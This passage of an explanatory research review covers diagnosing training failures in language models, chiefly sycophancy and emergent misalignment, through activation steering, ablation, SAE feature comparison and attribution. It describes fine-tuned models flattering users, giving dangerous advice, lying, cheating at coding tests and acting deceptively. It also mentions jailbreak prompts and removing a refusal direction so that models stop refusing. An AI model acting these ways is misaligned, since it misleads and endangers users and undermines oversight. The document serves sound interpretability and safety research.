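# Diagnosing training failures in language models by perturbing activations and weights

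## What does it mean to diagnose a training failure by perturbing the model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns its behaviour from very large amounts of text, and then from examples and rewards, rather than from rules written by engineers. Sometimes training leaves a behaviour that nobody wanted, such as flattering users or giving harmful advice. A developer can tell from the model's answers alone that the fault exists and how often it occurs, but not what caused it. Researchers have begun to look for the cause by perturbing the model itself. They alter the numbers it computes while it runs, edit the numbers stored during training, or train it a little further on chosen data, and they infer the cause from how the behaviour changes.

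### Models and training

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

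The models discussed here are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. A layer has two parts: attention, in which several units called heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP that works on each token separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write one layer's update as

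$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and LN is a rescaling step. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the vector has 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can add something too, and the later layers will process the altered vector as they would any other.

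Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages, which developers call post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and each update makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

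Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples of their own. To save computation, they often keep the original weights fixed and train only a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weights. The adapter is small because it is the product of two thin matrices, and the width of those matrices is called the rank. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used rank 32. For a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, that means training about 330,000 numbers instead of 26 million.

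### Three things that "the cause" can mean

The training cause of a behaviour is the data, reward or gap in training without which the model would not have learned it. The internal mediator is the activation feature or part of the weights through which the trained model produces it. The prompt trigger is whatever in the input elicits it on a given occasion. Research on flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, shows how distinct these can be, because separate groups have investigated each one while learning almost nothing about the other two.

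In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This explanation covers the cause in training but not what changed inside the model. OpenAI also described no training run without the new signal, so the explanation is a judgement rather than a tested result.

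In Qwen3-30B-Instruct and several other open models, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation over replies that did not show it from the average over replies that did. They found separate directions for praising the user, agreeing with a user's false claim and agreeing with a true claim. Adding or subtracting one of these directions strongly shifted the matching behaviour and barely changed the others. This is good evidence that these models have an internal mediator of praise, but it is not evidence about which training data produced it.

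*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, studied sycophancy using only prompts and outputs. The team wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions and turned each into statements with the same content. When GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 replied to the statements, graders' sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher than for the questions, and the effect grew as the user expressed more certainty. Knowing the trigger was enough to partly remedy the problem. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

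The term "sycophancy" can also cover several faults with different causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open checkpoints, from base models to released ones. Every base model already shifted its answer toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer when the user merely objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. Earlier studies had variously blamed pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Yao and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the usual measure, the rate of changed answers, which combines the strength of a suggestion's effect with how strongly the model favored its original answer.

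The mediators split in a similar way. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the false agreement and reduced accuracy only slightly. A bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads. Neither group tested whether pretraining built the opinion heads and post-training built the others, though both studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The results fit that explanation imperfectly, because the opinion heads also act when a user objects in a second turn and proposes another answer, a case that Yao and colleagues count with the behaviour that post-training installs.

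### Three ways to perturb a model

Investigators most often perturb a model by changing its activations. They can add a direction (steering), remove a component or direction (ablation), or copy in activations from a run on a different prompt (patching). Such experiments can distinguish internal processes that produce the same output, which reading the output alone can't do. Chen and colleagues built two prompts that both move the model's answer from option D to option B. In one, the user states a wrong opinion, and in the other, two options exchange labels so that B is now correct. The researchers then copied activations from the original run into each altered run, one layer at a time, at the last token. The original answer began to return at about layer 12 with the opinion prompt, but only at layer 17 with the exchanged labels. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers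 before the model retrieves any answer.

A change to the weights applies to every input. An investigator can delete some weights, subtract the change that fine-tuning made, or add random noise, and then see which behaviours remain. The results give evidence about where training stored a learned behaviour and whether it can be removed without damaging the model's other abilities.

A short further fine-tune shows how little training it takes to induce or remove a fault. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring one model's measured rate of bad behavior back to zero. An investigator can also train copies of a model on datasets that differ in a single respect and compare the results. Because retraining changes the data or reward directly, it comes closer than the other two methods to testing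 what in training caused the fault.

### Emergent misalignment, the recurring test case

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data behaves harmfully in many other contexts. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant's code had security holes. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Later work found the same effect with other kinds of data. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank first.

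Betley and colleagues compared their model with two controls, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
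| Educational-insecure | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The assistant's replies are identical in the first row and the last, so insecure code cannot be the whole training cause. Betley and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on whether the reply makes sense without assuming bad intentions. Their later work weakens the control somewhat. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational set gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues phrased the questions like the training prompts. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the educational framing seems to have limited the misalignment to certain prompts rather than preventing it.

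The usual measure is the misalignment rate. Researchers sample many answers to open questions, and a second model (GPT-4o in the original work) scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence condition is needed because gibberish and refusals can also get low alignment scores. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after the fact, for interesting behaviour, so 6% is the safer estimate of how widely the fault spread.

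Misalignment rates of a few per cent need careful interpretation. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. The aesthetic data produced 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones, or 5.9%. (The same count is 4.5% of all 1,200 sampled answers, and papers differ in which total they use.) *Position* concludes that benign data can cause emergent misalignment, but the result could equally mean that the judge marks down answers that are merely odd or distasteful. Nadaf found that his judge, a Qwen model, used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. In his own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code gave rates of 1.8 to 5.2% and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, the opposite order from the original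 result.

The effect has been reproduced in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did, which addresses much of the problem of harmless data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used 44 questions and a stricter judge, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Betley and colleagues.

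Emergent misalignment is well suited to studying diagnosis because researchers know something about its cause in all three senses. They know the training data because they chose it. Wang and colleagues found a candidate mediator, a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they named the toxic persona. Dubiński and colleagues found triggers. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmless chat and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the data. The model gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% when a system prompt told it to answer in the form of a Python string.

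### Necessity and sufficiency

When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, it gave misaligned answers. When they subtracted the direction from the misaligned models, such answers became rarer. Adding a component where a behaviour is absent tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Removing it where the behaviour is present tests whether the component is necessary.

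The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in a broken run does not repair the output, so A fails the test of sufficiency, even though removing it from a working run would break the output. If either component is enough, restoring A repairs the output, but removing A does not break it, because B is still there. An investigator who runs only one of the tests will miss parts of the circuit in one of these cases.

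Nadaf tested both removal and addition on his Qwen model, using a small set of directions he had extracted before any harmful fine-tune. Removing them from the activations throughout the fine-tune cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the untouched model raised the rate as high as 45.4%. Random directions of matching size had neither effect. However, removing the extracted directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach, so the model may have failed to learn that behaviour at all, rather than learning it without generalising.

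Finding a component that passes both tests does not establish a mechanism, which is an account of which parts compute what, from which inputs, to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by outputting "Prize". The neuron passes both tests because restoring it alone recovers the answer and corrupting it destroys the answer. But these results do not reveal the head or show how "Nobel" reached the neuron. They also hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, and a strong enough push along a direction may produce a behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a wider standard of evidence, in which a simpler replacement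 for the circuit also preserves the behaviour and the effects carry over to new examples. Even a circuit that met this standard would not show what in training caused the behaviour, because these tests all examine the model after training.

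## How does adding or removing a direction test a suspected cause?

A suspected mediator is often a single direction in the residual stream, such as the toxic persona direction in GPT-4o. An investigator has to estimate the direction from examples of the behaviour before adding or removing it.

### Estimating the direction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a simple version called activation addition. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They added the difference to the activations while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love.

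A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. The team recorded the activation at that letter. Other studies use whole answers and average the activations over their tokens. In each case the direction is a difference of means:

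$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

where $H^+$ holds the activations from answers with the behaviour and $H^-$ those from answers without it, all from the same layer.

This vector includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the misaligned answers mention money more often, $v$ will partly be a direction for money. Nadaf reduced this problem by giving the model the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference had to come from the description.

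### Adding it and projecting it out

To steer, the investigator adds a multiple of the direction to the activation $h$ as the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. To project the direction out, the investigator first divides $v$ by its length to get $\hat v$, which has length one. The dot product $h \cdot \hat v$ then measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the investigator subtracts exactly that much:

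$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands. Two misaligned answers give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), with a mean of (3, 2, 2). Two ordinary answers give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, −1), with a mean of (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the ordinary mean from the misaligned mean gives $v$ = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so $\hat v$ is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The misaligned mean has a reading of 4 along $\hat v$, and the ordinary mean has a reading of 1. The table shows what each operation does to three activations.

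| Activation | Reading | Add $v$ | Subtract $v$ | Project out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the ordinary mean | 1 | (3, 2, 2), reading 4 | (−1, 0, −2), reading −2 | (1/3, 2/3, −2/3), reading 0 |
| (5, 4, 2), strongly misaligned | 6 | (7, 5, 4), reading 9 | (3, 3, 0), reading 3 | (1, 2, −2), reading 0 |
| (1, 0, −1), no misalignment | 0 | (3, 1, 1), reading 3 | (−1, −1, −3), reading −3 | (1, 0, −1), reading 0 |

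Adding $v$ once turns the ordinary mean into the misaligned mean. Subtracting it lowers every reading by 3. The strongly misaligned activation is still close to the misaligned mean afterwards, while the last one ends up at −3, far below both groups. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the fixed vector doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour is already present.

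Projection always sets the reading to zero, which may not be normal. In this example, ordinary answers have an average reading of 1, so an investigator who wants to restore the ordinary state can set the reading to 1 instead.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Investigators usually choose the layer by trying many. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that a vector for weddings already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and then weakened. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. When they plotted the activations of the two groups of answers at each layer, the groups for refusal separated abruptly at layer 10, which suggests that earlier layers have no clear direction to push along. In late layers, too little computation presumably remains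 for the push to change the answer.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried both steering every token and steering only the tokens the model generated.

Steering strength is hard to set because steering too strongly damages the text. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that stronger steering made replies follow the user's instruction less well with every method they tested. In the earlier layers they tested, even the target concept became more prominent at first and then less so as strength increased.

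Incoherent output can be mistaken for either result an investigator is looking for. A faulty model that produces gibberish may appear repaired, because gibberish contains no harmful advice. A healthy model that produces it may appear misaligned, which the coherence condition in the misalignment rate is meant to prevent. Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the unsteered, aligned model's coherence, and chose the one with the strongest effect on the trait.

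There isn't always a strength at which a model is broadly misaligned but still coherent. When Nadaf looked for one in a series of tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, coherence fell below his threshold before broad misalignment appeared. The 45.4% misalignment rate he got by steering the same model may therefore come from a model that was already breaking down, even though the rate excludes the least coherent answers.

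When researchers try many layers and strengths, the best of them may look good by luck. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by using half of their test instructions to choose the strength and the other half to report results.

### The induce-and-repair test

The induce-and-repair test checks whether a direction is both sufficient and necessary for a fault. The investigator adds the direction to a healthy model to see whether the fault appears, and subtracts it from the faulty model or projects it out to see whether the fault disappears.

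If adding the direction to the healthy model produces the fault, the model's later layers can turn activity along that direction into the faulty behaviour, though training may have caused the fault in another way. If removing the direction from the faulty model corrects the fault and the model otherwise works as before, the fault depends on activity along the direction or on something else that the removal disturbs. Repeating both tests with random vectors of the same length helps rule out general disturbance as the explanation.

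Many later studies follow work on refusal that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. As Nadaf recounts, they found a direction whose removal stopped chat models from refusing requests and whose addition made them refuse harmless ones. They removed the direction at every layer but added it at only one, so the two interventions weren't quite symmetrical. They also made no claim about what the direction represented in the model.

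An investigator can try to repair a fault by projecting the suspected direction out or by pushing against it. Projecting it out sets the component along that direction to zero, which tests whether the fault survives without it. Pushing against it can drive the component past zero and produce the opposite behaviour, which may hide a fault that arose somewhere else.

An experiment by Herbster and colleagues illustrates the difference. They extracted an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used it on a copy that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made misaligned. Their method changes only tokens whose reading $h \cdot \hat v$ is below a threshold, and raises these to a target $s$:

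$$h \leftarrow h + (s - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

The fine-tune had lowered the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4%, far above the original score. In a separate run, the same steering raised the original model from 53.6% to 81.2%. Since the original and misaligned models ended at nearly the same level, the method seems to impose honesty regardless of the starting point. This makes it useful as a remedy, but the result gives little evidence about what the financial data changed. Herbster and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the fine-tune left the honesty direction largely intact.

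### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

The best-known application of the test to emergent misalignment is *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, which Anna Soligo and colleagues published in 2025. According to Nadaf, they worked with several fine-tunes of one instruction-tuned model, made with low-rank adapters on different harmful datasets, and computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer of each. Later papers disagree about which two groups Soligo and colleagues compared. Nadaf describes a contrast between the fine-tuned model and its starting point, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe a difference of means over the fine-tuned model's activations.

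Soligo and colleagues reduced one fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% by projecting the layer-24 direction out at every layer. Projecting it out at layer 24 alone lowered the rate only to 4%, perhaps because later layers added it back. Projecting the same vector out of models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Herbster and colleagues note that the direction can also induce misalignment.

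The directions from different fine-tunes were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Soligo and colleagues also examined a rank-1 adapter, which can add only multiples of one fixed vector to a layer's output. That vector was almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, with a cosine of 0.04, even though it would seem the obvious candidate for the misalignment direction. The cosine is still about 2.9 standard deviations from zero, because cosines between random vectors of 5,120 numbers average zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5120, or 0.014.

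The two vectors were still connected. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the adapter's update lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, and by layer 40 the adapter's downstream effects had reached a cosine similarity of 0.42 with that direction. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the adapter needs the difference-of-means direction to cause misalignment in later layers. Training can apparently write one vector into the model, which later layers convert into activity along another. Finding the second vector therefore identifies part of the mediator, but not the change that training made.

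The agreement between these fine-tunes could depend on the data or on the model they all started from. Li and colleagues extracted directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3.1, and included datasets of code.

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
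| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The similarity between directions seems to depend heavily on the format of the training examples. Training on bad medical advice gave a direction closer to the one from harmless but odd aesthetic preferences written as chat than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. Directions may therefore be similar partly because their training examples share a format.

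Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions were interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own direction at layer 32 cut this to 1.30%, but projecting out the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result covers only one pair of datasets in one model, but it shows that a direction from one misaligned model can't be assumed to repair another.

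*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) looked for similarities in the attention heads of different fine-tunes. It estimated a direction for each fine-tune separately and selected five heads in each. Replacing these heads' contributions with the base model's reduced misalignment more than matched random replacements did. Three head locations recurred across the fine-tunes, and activations from one model could partly substitute for another's at those locations. The fine-tunes may therefore share some mechanisms even where their directions differ.

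### How reliable is steering as an instrument?

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with other ways of controlling a model. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The team also tested how well each method could distinguish text containing the concept from text without it. On this detection test, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

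| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that edits activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe, a classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

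The comparison with prompting matters less for diagnosis than for control. A developer who wants a model to mention a bridge should use a prompt, but a prompt doesn't test whether a particular direction causes a behaviour. The gap between detection and steering scores matters more for diagnosis. The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well, but the probe scored less than half as much at steering. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction. Weak steering is also inconclusive, because the steering method may have failed even if the hypothesis is correct.

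Herbster and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading of AxBench. They attribute much of the poor performance to the examples used to compute the direction and to the choice of layer, and they report strong results on honesty and compassion in two models, with 70 and 27 billion parameters. They studied these two traits in detail rather than rerunning the benchmark on its 500 concepts. They also found that plain addition could match their more selective methods at its best setting, but it got much worse with small changes in layer or strength, and it lowered scores on three tests of general ability.

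Steering effects also vary widely from prompt to prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how far steering shifted the model's preference toward the answer that showed the behaviour. The average shift was positive, but on about a third of the questions the preference moved away from that answer, as an earlier study by Daniel Tan and colleagues had found. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

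Braun and colleagues found that a vector worked better when the differences from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along it. An investigator can check both before steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is too simple to approximate how a model represents the behaviour. Repeated estimates of the same vector varied widely with 5 to 30 examples, but had cosine similarities above 0.99 with 200 to 500. These results all come from one fairly old model and multiple-choice questions, so the exact proportions may not apply to longer answers or newer models.

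Small changes to a prompt can alter the behaviour under study even without steering. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. In four misaligned models, the average gap between a question's best and worst versions was between 51 and 74 points on a 100-point scale of harmfulness. They then tested whether an extracted misalignment direction could predict the changes caused by added tokens and by paraphrasing. Its correlation with the scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, depending on the model and the type of change. The apparent success of a repair measured on only eight fixed questions could therefore depend largely on their exact wording, and testing several versions of each question is an easy way to check.

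## How are suspect features found by comparing models before and after training?

A difference of means gives an investigator one direction, which mixes together everything that differs between two groups of answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a long list of separate candidates instead. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder reads an activation $a$ and assigns each feature $i$ a strength $f_i$, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

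$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Because only a few features can be active at once, many represent something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or legal language.

The SAE that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active at each token. They trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining documents, because they hypothesised that the concepts behind surprising generalisation form during pretraining.

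Steering shows whether a feature affects a behaviour, but there are too many features to test them all. Testing 2.1 million features at a single steering strength, with one answer to each of the team's 44 questions, would require about 92 million graded answers. Investigators therefore use a calculation that needs little compute to choose a shortlist, and steer only with those features.

### Ranking features by how much they changed

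Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much fine-tuning had raised their activity. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. To get a stable ranking, they averaged the increase over nine misaligned models, each trained on a different set of obviously bad answers. They kept about 1,000 features and steered the original GPT-4o with each. For the most effective features, they then adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

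The ten features that remained all passed the induce-and-repair test. The strongest was the toxic persona, which had only the tenth-largest increase in activity. The others ranked as low as 573rd, and six of the ten ranked below 100th. The size of the change was therefore useful for narrowing down the features, but it poorly predicted how much each one mattered.

The name "toxic persona" is an interpretation based on several kinds of evidence. In ordinary web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about the buildings they shot at. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The output words closest to the feature's direction include "killing", "executions" and "assault". Steering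 GPT-4o with the feature made it answer like a comically evil character. These observations are consistent, but the words on which the feature is most active often have no obvious link to toxicity.

Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice. The team used this finding to explain emergent misalignment. In their account, pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious or mocking. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these malicious and mocking characters because they make the bad advice more probable, so the model shows more of their other habits too.

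The features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase them. Different training data also activated different combinations of features. Training on obviously wrong advice raised the activation of two of the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice raised that of an understatement feature. No misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature, so "the toxic persona causes emergent misalignment" is too simple a summary even for GPT-4o.

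The toxic persona's activity provided information that the misalignment score did not. It separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main set of fine-tunes, which included models trained on good advice. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written datasets, some of them harmless, and the resulting models gave misaligned and often garbled answers while the toxic persona was hardly active. This low activity suggests that their fault differs from that of the models trained on bad advice, although the score alone would have grouped them together.

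However, a rise in a feature's activity does not show that the feature produces a particular behaviour. The team trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tests. The trained model scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona activity rose and it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature did not increase such answers, but steering it with a deception feature did. Judging by the steering results, the rise in toxic persona activity does not explain this behaviour.

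Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their problem was fairly easy. They already knew the fault, a judge model could detect it, and the fine-tune was short and narrow enough that the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without questions chosen to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But the steering test that followed needs a known behaviour to measure, and the team did not know how to do without it.

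*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It ranked 131,072 feature directions by their similarity to the mean activation difference at the last token of the prompt, and kept the top 200. These included features for fictional villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Setting ten selected features to zero in one layer reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

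This result is weaker than GPT-4o's for two reasons. The best match among the selected features had a cosine similarity of only 0.141 with the mean difference, so it accounts for about 2% of that vector's squared length. In Llama, the selected features also rose surprisingly much after training on good data, though less than after training on bad data, so part of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

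### Features that training suppressed

Fine-tuning can also weaken features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) searches through the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these relate to explaining things, answering questions and giving sensible advice.

The feature whose activation fell most was also the best at repairing the models. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while the other features that reduced misalignment all made the answers less coherent. It is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn, where it is also the most active of all the features. Text that activates it resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. OpenAI therefore named it the assistant persona.

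In the induce-and-repair test, adding many of these features repaired the misaligned models, but subtracting them from the original model did little to misalign it. Suppressing the assistant persona made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical" rather than malicious. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. If so, losing the assistant persona is not enough to cause misalignment, and something else has to supply the malicious content.

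The team "restored" every feature by adding it at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector, rather than by the amount fine-tuning had removed. This makes the repair harder to interpret, because a push that large might make almost any model sound like a helpful assistant, much as honesty steering raised healthy and misaligned models to the same score. Returning the feature to its original level would better test whether its loss contributed to the fault.

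### Estimating each feature's effect on an answer

The features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and ranking features by change requires a closely related healthy model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) try to avoid both problems with attribution, which uses only the faulty model. It estimates how much less likely a particular answer would have been if one feature had stayed at its average level.

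Let $L$ be the log-loss of an answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it after a certain prompt. Let $a$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d$ the feature's direction, scaled to length one. Setting the reading along $d$ to its average value changes the activation to

$$a' = a - \big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

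The exact effect of removing a feature's extra activity is $\Delta L = L(a') - L(a)$. If $\Delta L$ is positive, the answer becomes less likely without the extra activity, which means the activity was helping to produce the answer. Calculating $\Delta L$ exactly requires running the model again for each feature.

A gradient makes this unnecessary. The gradient $g$ records how quickly $L$ changes as each number in $a$ changes, and one backward pass through the model computes all of it. For a small enough change, the loss follows a straight line:

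$$L(a') \approx L(a) + g\cdot(a'-a)$$

Substituting the expression for $a'$ gives the estimate:

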